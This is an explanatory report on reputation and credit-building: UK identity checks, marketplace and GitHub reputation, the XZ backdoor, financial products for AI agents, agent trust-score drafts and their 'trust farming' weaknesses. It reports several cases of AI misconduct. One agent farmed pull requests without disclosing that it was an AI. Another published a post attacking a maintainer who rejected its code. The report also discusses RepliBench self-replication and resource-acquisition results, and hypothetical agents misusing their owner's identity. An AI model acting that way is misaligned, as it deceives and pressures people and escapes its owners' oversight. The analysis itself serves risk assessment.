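Britain, by contrast, has required directors since November 18, 2025 to verify their identities before they can register a company. They can do this with Companies House, the government's company registrar, or through an authorized firm. The requirement also covers "people with significant control", the British counterpart of beneficial owners. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), these include anyone who holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influences key decisions. They have 14 days to verify after a new company registers.

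Existing directors and controllers had deadlines spread over the following year. About 90 percent of live companies had complied by November 2026, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). During the process, more than 75,000 pieces of personal data were corrected and 14,000 inaccurate addresses were found for people with significant control. Many of these could be old addresses or typing errors, so the figures show that the register was unreliable but not how much of it was fraudulent.

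The Insolvency Service, a government agency, brought its first prosecutions over identity checks against real people who had not complied. On September 16, 2026, a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). The largest fine went to a man who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague keep acting as a director. Fines this small would hardly deter a fraud ring, though persistent offenders can also be disqualified as directors.

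According to Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*, the British registrar has postponed identity checks on people who file documents for companies until at least November 2026. It wants to finish verifying directors first. Even without the checks on filers, it is now harder to use an invented director in Britain than in most US states. The director checks are less effective against a real person who verifies their identity and then lets someone else, or software, run the company.

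### Reputation on marketplaces and software platforms

Buyers on an online marketplace can rarely find out who a seller is, so they look at the account's age, its number of completed sales and its ratings from earlier buyers. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, measured what such a record is worth. An established eBay dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more for the lots from the established account. One or two bad ratings on a new account made no measurable difference.

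That result comes from one dealer in cheap goods twenty years ago, and the premium may well be larger where buyers have more to lose. But even a small premium on every sale gives sellers a reason to manufacture a record. *Reputation in Online Auctions* (Brown and Morgan, 2006) describes eBay listings for nearly worthless items, priced at about a penny, whose buyers wanted the good rating that came with the sale. Like the small purchases a fraudster repays on a first credit card, these sales were real but didn't help predict how the account would be used later.

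Others buy ratings directly. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The products' average ratings rose briefly, and the manipulation had a large effect on sales. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. Genuine customers' reviews eventually corrected the ratings, but only after many of those customers had bought the product.

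GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, lets users "star" projects they like, and programmers often take the number of stars as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues) found that fake starring surged in 2024 and that most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects containing malware. For projects that seemed to want stars simply to attract users, the benefit lasted less than two months.

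A record of accepted code is harder to fake than a GitHub star, because somebody has to read the code. Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and try to improve. On GitHub, an outsider proposes a change in a "pull request", and a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, accepts or rejects it. Contributors who consistently make good changes may eventually receive commit access, which lets them alter the project directly. Maintainers judge them by their earlier work and rarely ask for a legal name.

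### The XZ Utils backdoor

An attacker using the name Jia Tan earned this kind of trust at XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained the tools for years as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from mailing lists and project records.

Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch on October 29, 2021. Collin accepted one of his changes the following February, and more good work followed. In April 2022, other correspondents began to complain that the project was moving too slowly. Two of them, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", pressed Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that the project was a hobby. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

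The complainers' email addresses appeared almost nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. The complainers were probably fake identities created to push Collin into sharing control. By December 30, 2022, fourteen months after his first patch, Jia Tan had commit access. He published his first release in March 2023 and arranged for an automated bug-finding service to send its reports to him.

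He did not add the backdoor until February 23, 2024, almost 28 months after his first patch. He hid it in files that the project used for testing, which reviewers had little reason to inspect, and changed the release package so that some systems would build the hidden code into the program. The backdoor would have let him run commands remotely, without logging in, on machines running certain versions of Linux. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why remote logins on his machine were slightly slow, and reported it in late March. By then, test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, had already included the bad release.

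Like the holder of a sleeper account, Jia Tan behaved well while the trust was worth more to him than the attack. His good work was real, so a closer review of it would probably have found nothing wrong. A maintainer could have asked for proof of identity, but open-source projects depend on strangers' help, and many honest contributors use pseudonyms. No one has publicly identified the person or people behind the name.

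### An AI agent's contribution record

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects, Targets Maintainers via Cold Outreach* that an AI agent had built this kind of record much faster. The agent used the name Kai Gritun, and its GitHub account dated from February 1. By mid-month it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects. Socket counted 23 resulting commits in 22 projects, including Nx, a widely used tool for building software, and a popular plugin that checks JavaScript code for mistakes.

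Socket learned of the agent because it emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket engineer who also maintains the database PouchDB. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, cited changes that other projects had accepted from it, and offered to work on his projects. Its GitHub profile did not mention that it was an AI. The agent also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, so a person hoping to earn money was probably behind it. Socket called the activity reputation farming but did not report any malicious code.

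Jia Tan waited more than three months before Collin accepted a change that listed Jia Tan as its author. The agent had changes accepted in 22 projects within about two weeks, although it was asking many maintainers at once and most of its requests had not succeeded. Its speed is strong evidence that AI can produce small, acceptable fixes in quantity, but much weaker evidence that an agent could repeat the XZ attack. Jia Tan gained access because one tired maintainer gradually handed over work, and there is no sign that any project gave the agent commit access. Still, a long list of accepted fixes might help the agent with the next maintainer, just as a first tradeline helps a borrower with the next lender.

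The same month, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request from another agent. The agent, which appeared to run on OpenClaw, then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026). Shambaugh described this as an attempt to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. The agent attacked him under its own name and drew attention to itself. The XZ attackers had also pressured a maintainer, but they did so through invented bystanders and kept their main account polite.

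Maintainers now have less time to examine each newcomer. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that AI-written security reports, many of them vague or wrong, were flooding volunteers' inboxes. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's own maintainers face a surge of pull requests and are rethinking how they decide which contributors to trust. If accepted fixes become easy to produce, they will be weaker evidence of a contributor's commitment, and maintainers may fall back on people they already know. That would keep out some bad agents, but also many honest beginners.

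### Where a human being has to appear

Companies, sellers and programmers gain trust much as borrowers do, by building a history. That history can be accurate and still mislead strangers about who is behind it. Whether anyone has to confirm that a human is involved varies greatly.

| Record | What builds it up | Where a human being must appear |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit file | Lenders' reports of borrowing and repayment | At the bank, which must identify its customer; the bureau meets nobody |
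| US company | Registration, tax number and bank account | On the tax application and at the company's first account with each bank |
| UK company | Registration and yearly filings | At registration, when directors must verify their identities |
| Business credit file | Suppliers' reports of paid invoices | Nowhere, unless a lender wants an owner's guarantee |
| Marketplace account | Sales and ratings | At the marketplace, for US sellers above a certain volume |
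| Open-source account | Accepted code | In the platform's terms, usually without proof |

The INFORM Consumers Act, a US law in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to collect and verify bank, tax and contact details from anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new goods worth $5,000 or more in total within a year. The law does not cover smaller sellers, so an account can gain its first ratings before the requirement applies. GitHub's terms have long required a human to create each account and take responsibility for any automated account, but an email address is normally enough to sign up.

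Failure also has milder consequences on most platforms. A default stays on a consumer's credit file for seven years, while a seller or programmer who loses a good reputation can often open another account the same day. In the eBay experiment, starting without a history cost the seller only about 8 percent of the price. An open-source account cannot be used to borrow money, but in the XZ case one nearly gave its holder access to many other people's computers.

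## The accounts and credit that AI agents can hold today

An AI agent can build a record of accepted code on GitHub under a made-up name, but a loan requires a borrower who can owe money. Several companies now advertise accounts, cards and even loans for agents. Under current law an agent cannot be the account holder or be liable for the debt, so for each product it helps to ask who holds the account and who must pay if the agent does not.

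### Software cannot owe a debt

Only a legal person, meaning a human or an organization such as a company, can have debts. The law does not treat software as a legal person, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that explicitly deny it that status.

Lenders write the same assumption into their contracts. WebBank's *Cleo Credit Builder Card Important Disclosures and Agreement* (2023), for a card aimed at people who want to improve their credit record, requires cardholders to certify that they have the legal capacity to enter into the contract and to agree to be liable for payment. An agent that accepted those terms in its own name would be making a false statement, and the bank would have nobody to collect from.

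An agent can, however, bind someone else to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract without any human reviewing it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Attribution is easy to establish when an owner asked an agent to order printer paper and it did, but much harder when an agent acting for no one opens a second account in its owner's name and hides it. The owner can argue that they never authorized the borrowing, and the lender can answer that the owner gave the agent the passwords. There is very little case law on who would win.

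### A company left to its software

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that US law already allows software to run a company with no human owner. In his scheme, a person sets up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, or owner. The company's operating agreement commits it to do whatever a certain program decides, and the person then resigns. In many states an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override that rule. In a variant, two LLCs own each other, so each has a member but neither has a human owner. The program would then control a legal person that could hold money and borrow.

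Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes. The statutes assume that an LLC has members, and Scherer did not expect courts to read them as accidentally giving software legal personality. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought Bayern was right and found the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that a program could come to control most types of company in most countries. He thought these companies would do best at crime, and that governments could not stop them because governments rarely know who controls the companies they register. States that compete for registration fees would also have little reason to find out.

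No court appears to have settled the matter. Even if Bayern is right about company law, a company with no people in it would have trouble opening a US bank account, because a bank has to identify at least one individual who manages the company. The scheme is more plausible for a company that opened its account while a human was still in charge. LoPucki's point about ignorance has some support in that case, since banks no longer have to ask about owners each time an existing customer opens another account. But the company would still find it hard to borrow, because lenders to small firms usually want a personal guarantee.

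### Accounts that agents operate for someone else

The products people actually use are much less exotic. A person or company holds the account, and the agent works it.

ANNA Money, a British provider of business accounts, ran an early demonstration. According to IT Brief UK's *AI agent opens UK business account end-to-end at ANNA Money* (2025), the company had an agent use its website as a human customer would. The agent entered the details of a new business, logged in, completed the identity checks, paid the fee and sent the application to Companies House. ANNA then automatically opened a business account and issued a virtual card. Boris Diakonov, a co-founder, said it was extraordinary that this worked the first time.

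All of this is ANNA's own account of one successful run on its own website, so it does not show how often an agent would fail. ANNA also did not say whose identity the agent used. A program has no passport or face, so the agent presumably submitted a real person's details, perhaps an employee's. If so, the test showed that an agent could handle the paperwork of an identity check, but not that it could pass one without a person. The test took place in August 2025, three months before Britain began identity checks on new directors, so a repeat today would need a verified director.

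In April 2026, Meow Technologies, a San Francisco financial company founded in 2021, launched a service that lets AI agents open and run business bank accounts. A customer tells a general-purpose assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to open an account, and the assistant connects to Meow's systems and fills in the application. According to Crawford (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, a post on Meow's own site, the agent can then issue physical and virtual cards, check balances, send invoices and start transfers. Meow charges no monthly fee, requires no minimum balance and does not run a credit check before issuing cards. It markets the service partly to short-lived projects and to companies "essentially built by AI".

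Meow says its sign-up includes know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which it sums up as "the agent initiates, you verify". It does not specify whose identity it checks, but federal rules would require it to check the company and the people who own or run it. Sensitive steps go through a secure link outside the chat. The Paypers, a payments trade publication, reported that Meow keeps account numbers from the AI.

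By default, an agent cannot move money out of a Meow account on its own. It requests a payment, and a person approves it, possibly by text message or in a chat app. The owner can switch bank transfers on or off, decide whether the agent may use cards, and cap each payment and the daily total. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) explains that Meow's own systems enforce these limits. This is safer than relying on the agent to follow them. However, a business that makes many payments can choose higher thresholds and fewer approvals, and approval by text message gives less protection if the agent can also read and answer its owner's messages.

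### Agents that shop with their owner's card

Consumer agents have narrower powers but far more potential users. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, reports that each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a web browser. A second program on the same machine, Sentinel, has to approve anything the agent sends to the internet and decides when to ask the user. Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe, which creates a card number that works for one purchase. Meta says the agent never sees the user's passwords or real card details.

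Muse reached Britain in November. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that users there must approve every purchase separately, even at a shop they have already connected. This lets them stop an agent from buying something they never asked for. It is less effective against ordinary errors because, as GeekRadar points out, an order for shoes in the wrong size can have a believable total.

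OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, got a similar payment system on November 13. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped build it and that it was first available to US subscribers on the ChatGPT Pro plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes the steps. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, they see the items, the total and the card, and approve with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user approved.

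In both systems the user holds the account, and the debt is an ordinary card debt. The user keeps the card's usual rights, such as the right to dispute a charge for defective goods. It is less clear who pays for the agent's own mistakes, and this depends partly on the country. According to *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026), Meta accepts responsibility for more of these mistakes under its British terms than under its American ones.

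OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents make purchases without asking for approval each time, within limits on spending, categories or time. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's June agreement with Visa, users would set spending caps and restrict merchants instead of checking out each time, while Visa handled fraud detection and refunds. The companies said the system might also let coding agents buy computing power, the purchase that matters most for an agent trying to keep itself running. A spending cap limits the damage in any one month, but it doesn't show the owner what the agent is buying.

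### Loans to agents

A few companies go further and describe the agent itself as the borrower. FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026) relays the best-known claim, by the US company Bank of Bots, that it made the world's first loan to an AI agent. The agent applied and signed the agreement with a cryptographic key (a secret number that only the signer should hold). It received the money in USDC, a stablecoin, through a digital wallet that no bank controls. The agent is also meant to manage repayment. Adam Wininger, the chief executive, said that a machine now had "its own credit score, and its own credit line".

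The announcement gives no amount, interest rate or repayment date, so the loan may have been tiny. According to both the announcement and The Paypers, the agent's human operator completed KYC checks. If the operator is legally the borrower, this was a loan to a person or business whose software handled the paperwork. Otherwise, Bank of Bots has lent money that it cannot recover from anyone in court. The company may accept that while the sums are small, but unenforceable loans would be an unusual basis for a bank.

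According to the setup instructions from Bank of Bots, the operator chooses how far the agent may use the wallet and can change the agent's spending rules at any time. The agent builds a score by submitting proof of payments it has made, and can ask for a loan once the score is high enough.

Other lenders to agents work "on-chain", meaning that a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) holds the money and enforces the terms. Some of these loans rely on collateral and some on reputation.

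Collateral is something of value that a borrower deposits and the lender can take if the loan isn't repaid. Carl and Rottenstreich observed in 2023 that blockchain lenders commonly asked for collateral worth several times the loan, because cryptocurrency prices swing so much. Chainlink's *Agent Treasury*, a project from a programming competition, lets AI agents borrow against collateral. The agent deposits USDC in Aave, a large on-chain lending service, and the deposit earns interest. When the agent needs to spend, it proposes how much to borrow against the deposit and whom to pay, and its owner approves.

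A lender with good collateral does not need to know or trust the borrower. An agent acting for no one could therefore borrow against collateral if the lending program accepted any wallet, but it would have to already own the collateral. The loan would let the agent spend without giving up its savings, but it would need financial standing to spend more than it owns.

Loans based on reputation would do that, and so far the published amounts are small. Moloc, an on-chain lending project, sets limits for borrowers with no deposit by counting the loans they have repaid:

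| Loans repaid | Most the agent can borrow |
|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | $10 |
| 50 to 99 | $50 |
| 100 to 199 | $150 |
| 200 to 499 | $350 |
| 500 or more | $750 |

Agents that make a deposit can borrow up to the deposit times a "credit ratio", which is the average of two fractions. One is (loans repaid + 1) / (loans taken + 2), and the other is (dollars repaid + 1) / (dollars borrowed + 2). A new borrower has a ratio of one half, so a $100 deposit supports a $50 loan. After 50 loans of $10, all repaid, the ratio is about 0.99. Even an agent with a perfect record can therefore borrow only about as much as it has deposited, and a good reputation only reduces the amount by which the deposit must exceed the loan.

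The no-deposit limits are the riskier part. Repaying 500 loans to gain a limit of $750 works out to $1.50 of credit per loan, a poor use of a person's time, but software might do it cheaply if the fees were low. In Moloc's quick-start guide, a bot is registered with a name and its operator's wallet address, and wallets cost almost nothing to create. A lender that cannot tell whether two wallets belong to the same operator has to assume that any new borrower might disappear without repaying, which is probably why the first loan is $10.

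Lending larger sums to agents is still mostly at the planning stage. Circle, the company behind USDC, lists a partner called bond.credit that plans to offer agents credit lines backed by trust scores and a form of insurance.

### How a reputation score for agents is calculated

All lenders of this kind need some measure of an agent's past behavior. Bank of Bots describes its score as "think FICO but for AI Agents". The score uses the agent's payment volume, the variety of parties it deals with, its account age and its repayment history, but the formula is proprietary. Two public proposals give more detail on how such a score could be calculated.

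ERC-8004 is a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, first proposed in August 2025 by authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It gives each agent an identity on the blockchain and lets anyone who has dealt with the agent post a rating. A rating is a number, with optional labels and a link to further evidence, such as proof of payment. Anyone looking up an agent chooses which reviewers to count, and the registry returns the number of ratings from those reviewers and the average rating. If three chosen reviewers gave 80, 90 and 100, the average is 90. Someone who chooses different reviewers may get a different average for the same agent.

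This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the enquirer, or companies that build their own scores from the ratings, must do the harder work of deciding whom to believe. The standard stops an agent's owner from rating it from the owner's own wallet, but the owner can still use a second wallet without being detected by the standard. The agent's identity is also a transferable token, so a buyer could acquire its good ratings along with it, much as a dishonest buyer might acquire an old company for its clean record.

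*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a full formula for scoring trust in AI agents. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Sharif's company sells a service, AgentPass, that would do the scoring.

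The service would give each agent marks from 0 to 100 on five things:

- whether someone has verified that its code matches its description;
- the share of its past payments that went through without a dispute, reversal or other problem;
- how consistent its amounts, recipients and timing are;
- how long it has been registered and active;
- how few warning signs it has set off.

The basic score is the average of the five components. Every successful payment then adds half a point, up to 30 points, and bad behavior subtracts points. The penalty for inactivity is 10 points after 30 days and rises to 30 points after 90 days. The total, kept between 0 and 100, places the agent on one of five levels, which determine how much it may spend.

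The formula gives little weight to time. An agent with no marks for length of service and full marks for the rest averages 80, which is enough for the top level without any bonus. The bonus does not depend on the size of the payments, so sixty payments of a few cents each earn all 30 points.

These levels limit how much an agent may spend of the money it can already access, and a high score doesn't oblige anyone to lend to it. But a lender could easily use the score to decide whether to lend. *AGTP-TRUST* (Hood, 2026), another IETF draft, compares agent trust scores to credit ratings and proposes its own system as a foundation for agent credit scoring.

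### Scores earned cheaply

The obvious weakness is a version of bust-out fraud, in which someone raises an agent's score with many small, honest payments and then makes one large fraudulent one. Sharif calls this "trust farming" and proposes waiting periods as the main remedy, so that an agent must spend a minimum time at each level before moving up, however good its score.

In June 2026, Sharif published a second draft with longer waits and a minimum number of successful actions at each level. *ATTP* (Sharif, 2026) presents it as a replacement for the first. But in August he reissued the payment draft with the original, shorter waits, so it is unclear which rules he now prefers.

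| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Time at the level below, payment draft | Time at the level below, *ATTP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | – | – |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | No minimum | 24 hours and 5 actions |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 days | 7 days and 20 actions |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 14 days | 30 days and 100 actions |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 30 days | 90 days and 500 actions |

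According to the payment draft, a patient attacker could reach the top level in "60+ days", but the draft's own waiting periods add up to only 51. Under the June draft the minimum is 128 days. Both minimums are shorter than the six months a person needs for a first FICO score, and an agent at the top level may spend $200,000 a day. Sharif suggests that running an honest operation for that long may cost more than the fraud would bring in. That might be true for a human business, but it seems unlikely for an agent that makes a few small payments a day, unless somebody notices the fraud almost at once.

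The other remedies are meant to detect it. The payment draft has the service flag any payment more than five times the agent's average, more than ten payments within a minute, and payments at unusual hours. The service must block an agent that makes three or more payments within an hour at over 85 percent of its limit, because the agent may be testing how much it can get away with. But a single oversized payment lowers the agent's score by only five points, and the service does not have to block it. An agent with a score of 100 could make one and stay at the top level. *ATTP* is stricter, since an agent at the top level immediately drops two levels if it sets off three or more warnings at once.

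Some of the remedies are weaker than they look. The penalty for inactivity is meant to send a dormant agent back to the bottom after 90 days, but taking 30 points from a score of 100 leaves 70, which is in the second-highest level. The penalty also disappears when the agent becomes active again, so a sleeper could wait as long as it liked and lose almost nothing. Under the payment draft, the public cannot see the five separate marks, so that attackers cannot work on the weakest one. But the agent's owner can see them, and the owner is best placed to farm the score.

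Two further rules deal with people who run several agents. Payments between agents of the same developer earn no bonus, and one daily limit covers all of a developer's agents. These sensible rules fail if one person registers as two developers. The payment draft explains in detail how an agent proves that it holds its key, but not how a developer proves who they are. A synthetic identity or a few shell companies would defeat both rules, just as the New Jersey ring's sham merchants deceived the credit bureaus.

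For the top level, *ATTP* also requires the person or organization responsible for the agent to personally vouch for it. This would not stop a criminal, who would vouch for their own agent. It could stop an agent acting for no one, if the agent cannot give the approval itself. *ATTP* acknowledges that a valid signature proves only that somebody held the key, not that a human authorized the action.

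Tighter rules would also hurt honest agents. *ATTP* requires 90 days without any warning signs before the final promotion. An honest business agent could fail that test by placing one unusually large order or paying a bill in the middle of the night.

### Which records reach a credit bureau

Of the products described here, only the user's own credit card regularly affects a consumer credit file. When Dots or Muse buys something with that card, the amount becomes part of the balance on the user's tradeline, and the bureau does not see that software made the purchase. The user's file improves if the agent shops sensibly and the bills are paid, but overspending by the agent can damage it. The bureau normally receives no record of debit card purchases.

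Opening a business account at Meow or ANNA would not normally give anyone a new tradeline, because the account is not a loan. Meow's cards need no credit check, which suggests that they draw on money already in the account. The company's business credit file can still improve if the agent pays suppliers on time and those suppliers report the payments.

The scores from Bank of Bots, Moloc, ERC-8004 and Sharif's drafts are separate from the credit bureaus' records because they belong to a wallet or a key, not to a named person. A mortgage lender who looks up the operator of a well-rated agent will see neither the agent's repaid loans nor its defaults. An on-chain lender could report a loan to a bureau, but only under the name of a person who had agreed to take on the debt.

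## How much of the build-up AI agents could do themselves

To get an ordinary card or loan, an AI agent would need the identity of a real or invented person or company, and would then have to keep the accounts in good order for months. Criminals have the clearest reason to hand that work to software. So far, public evidence shows them using AI mainly to make false identities look real. There is much less evidence about whether they use it to maintain the accounts while credit builds up.

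### What criminals have done with AI so far

The best official evidence comes from banks' reports to the government. FinCEN (2024) found from these reports that criminals had opened accounts with false identities that banks suspected were made with generative AI. The criminals used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds, such as check fraud and online scams. Reports of suspected AI fakery began to increase in 2023.

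An account for laundering money doesn't need a credit score, and it can be useful within days. These cases show AI helping an invented customer to open an account, but they provide little evidence about the months that follow. They also overrepresent customers who behaved badly. Banks often recognized the fake documents only on a second look, in some cases because the account had shown other signs of trouble. They would have had no reason to recheck the documents of a customer who paid a small card bill every month.

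Businesses that supply fraudsters also use AI. Anthropic (2025) reported that someone had used its model, Claude, to build parts of a working synthetic identity service. The Department of Justice has prosecuted a bigger supplier, the website OnlyFake, which generated about 10,000 images of false identity documents between 2021 and 2024 and sold them in packages of up to 1,000. By comparison, the New Jersey ring created about 7,000 identities. eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* reports that the operator agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. OnlyFake's customers chose the details of each document from a menu, so it is hard to tell how much AI added to what ordinary image software could do.

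*What Is Real?*, an article on the Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement website, makes a much broader claim. It describes AI automating nearly the whole scheme, including the transactions that mature an account and raise its credit limit. The article draws on interviews with industry experts and published research but names no case in which this happened, so it is better read as an account of what the tools make possible. A companion paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats*, also warns of account takeovers and scam payments, neither of which requires a credit history.

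The growth figures are hard to reconcile. The Federal Reserve article cites a report that synthetic identity fraud increased eight-fold worldwide in 2025. TransUnion estimates that US lenders' exposure to synthetic identities fell from $3.1 billion to $2.6 billion in the same year. Both could be true if the growth happened in other countries or industries, or began from a very low count. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) repeats an estimate by FiVerity, an anti-fraud company, that losses passed $35 billion in 2023. That is more than eleven times TransUnion's estimate of US lenders' exposure at the end of that year. Either FiVerity counts much more than unpaid loans or one of the two companies is badly wrong.

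TransUnion's *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026) reports that businesses suspected fraud in 8.3 percent of attempts to create an account worldwide in 2025, up 18 percent from 2024. But the suspected rate fell across all online transactions, and the number of suspected attempts in US financial services dropped by 23 percent. Naureen Ali, who runs the company's US fraud business, concluded that criminals were "moving upstream", from misusing accounts to opening them.

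One would expect that if AI had made false applicants cheaper to produce. But the account-creation figure covers every industry from dating sites to gambling, includes breaches of a company's own policies, and doesn't separate invented people from stolen identities or cases that involved AI from those that didn't. Fraud on existing accounts also continues. In the first half of 2026, 81 percent of suspected digital fraud involved existing customers, according to EconoTimes' *TransUnion Says 81% of Suspected Digital Fraud Involved Existing Customer Interactions* (2026). People log in and pay far more often than they open accounts, so this share doesn't contradict Ali, though it does little to support her.

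Fraudsters have also managed for years with human labor. An indictment described by the IRS accuses two men and their associates of running a synthetic identity scheme from about 2012 to July 2024 and submitting about 1,072 online applications, or fewer than two a week. If the allegation is right, the work of filling in forms can hardly have limited them.

### The AI Security Institute's 11 tasks

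No published test appears to have had an agent build a credit history from start to finish. The nearest official evidence comes from RepliBench, a test suite from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that measures whether models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet and keep running there. It covers obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), copying the model to a new machine, and staying on that machine. Some tasks are relevant to building credit, such as passing simplified KYC checks and buying computing power from a cloud company.

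AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the suite's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

In its first RepliBench results, also from 2025, AISI found that the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. A model that succeeds on only 7 percent of attempts would meet that standard, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. One success in ten may be enough to open an account, because a rejected applicant can try another lender, but it is nowhere near enough to keep an account in good standing over months.

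AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If each of four steps worked 60 percent of the time and the agent had one attempt at each, all four would succeed only about 13 percent of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect test score would not show that a model could do this outside the laboratory, or would try to.

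AISI's 2025 results are now more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Copying was one of agents' weak points then, but in tests published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into deliberately vulnerable computers and set up a working copy of a model in 81 percent of attempts. An older open model managed between 6 and 19 percent. Well-defended machines are much harder to enter, and the tests did not measure how long a copy could stay in place. The 2025 figures are probably a minimum for what current agents can do in simplified settings.

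### An identity and some starting money

Getting an identity and starting money is not much of an obstacle for an agent working for a criminal. The criminal provides an invented identity and the first few hundred dollars, and the agent takes over the upkeep. An honest owner also provides the money, along with a real identity.

An agent acting for no one has to find both by itself. RepliBench's first results listed KYC checks among the tasks models struggled with. The agent in the ANNA Money demonstration presumably had a real person's details. The easiest identity for an agent acting for no one to misuse would probably be its owner's, since the owner's details may already be in the files it works with. This takes little skill, but the owner, like any victim of identity theft, may notice.

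Starting takes little money, because a fraudster builds up the first account with small purchases. Agents also have a growing number of ways to handle money. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that let AI systems use financial tools. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, new connectors increasingly let the AI make transfers and trades as well as read data. AISI did not check whether the connectors worked as their publishers described.

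Earning the money is a harder test. In Project Vend, which began in March 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. Claude started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

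A second phase, with newer models and another agent acting as manager, mostly eliminated the loss-making weeks. But the agents were still easy to talk into bad deals. When the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

Customers in both offices knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed testing it, so these trials were harder than running an ordinary small business would be. On the other hand, somebody else had found the premises, the customers and the starting money. An agent that had to pay for its own computing could not keep running if it lost 20 percent in a month. The second phase suggests that this weakness was at least partly temporary. An agent that only needed to cover a small card bill could also choose a far simpler business than a shop.

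### Months of steady repayment

Paying bills on time is the part of building credit that least needs AI, though it sounds the most suitable for software. Most banks will pay a card bill automatically each month, and ordinary software could have made the repayments on thousands of accounts decades ago.

AI adds the ability to handle unexpected events, such as a letter asking for a document or a failed payment. Even so, the work leaves some room for error. Someone with one card has to make only six payments in six months. An agent that gets each payment right 95 percent of the time has about a 74 percent chance of getting all six right, and one that is 99 percent reliable has a 94 percent chance. Lenders also generally wait until a payment is 30 days late before reporting it to a credit bureau, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

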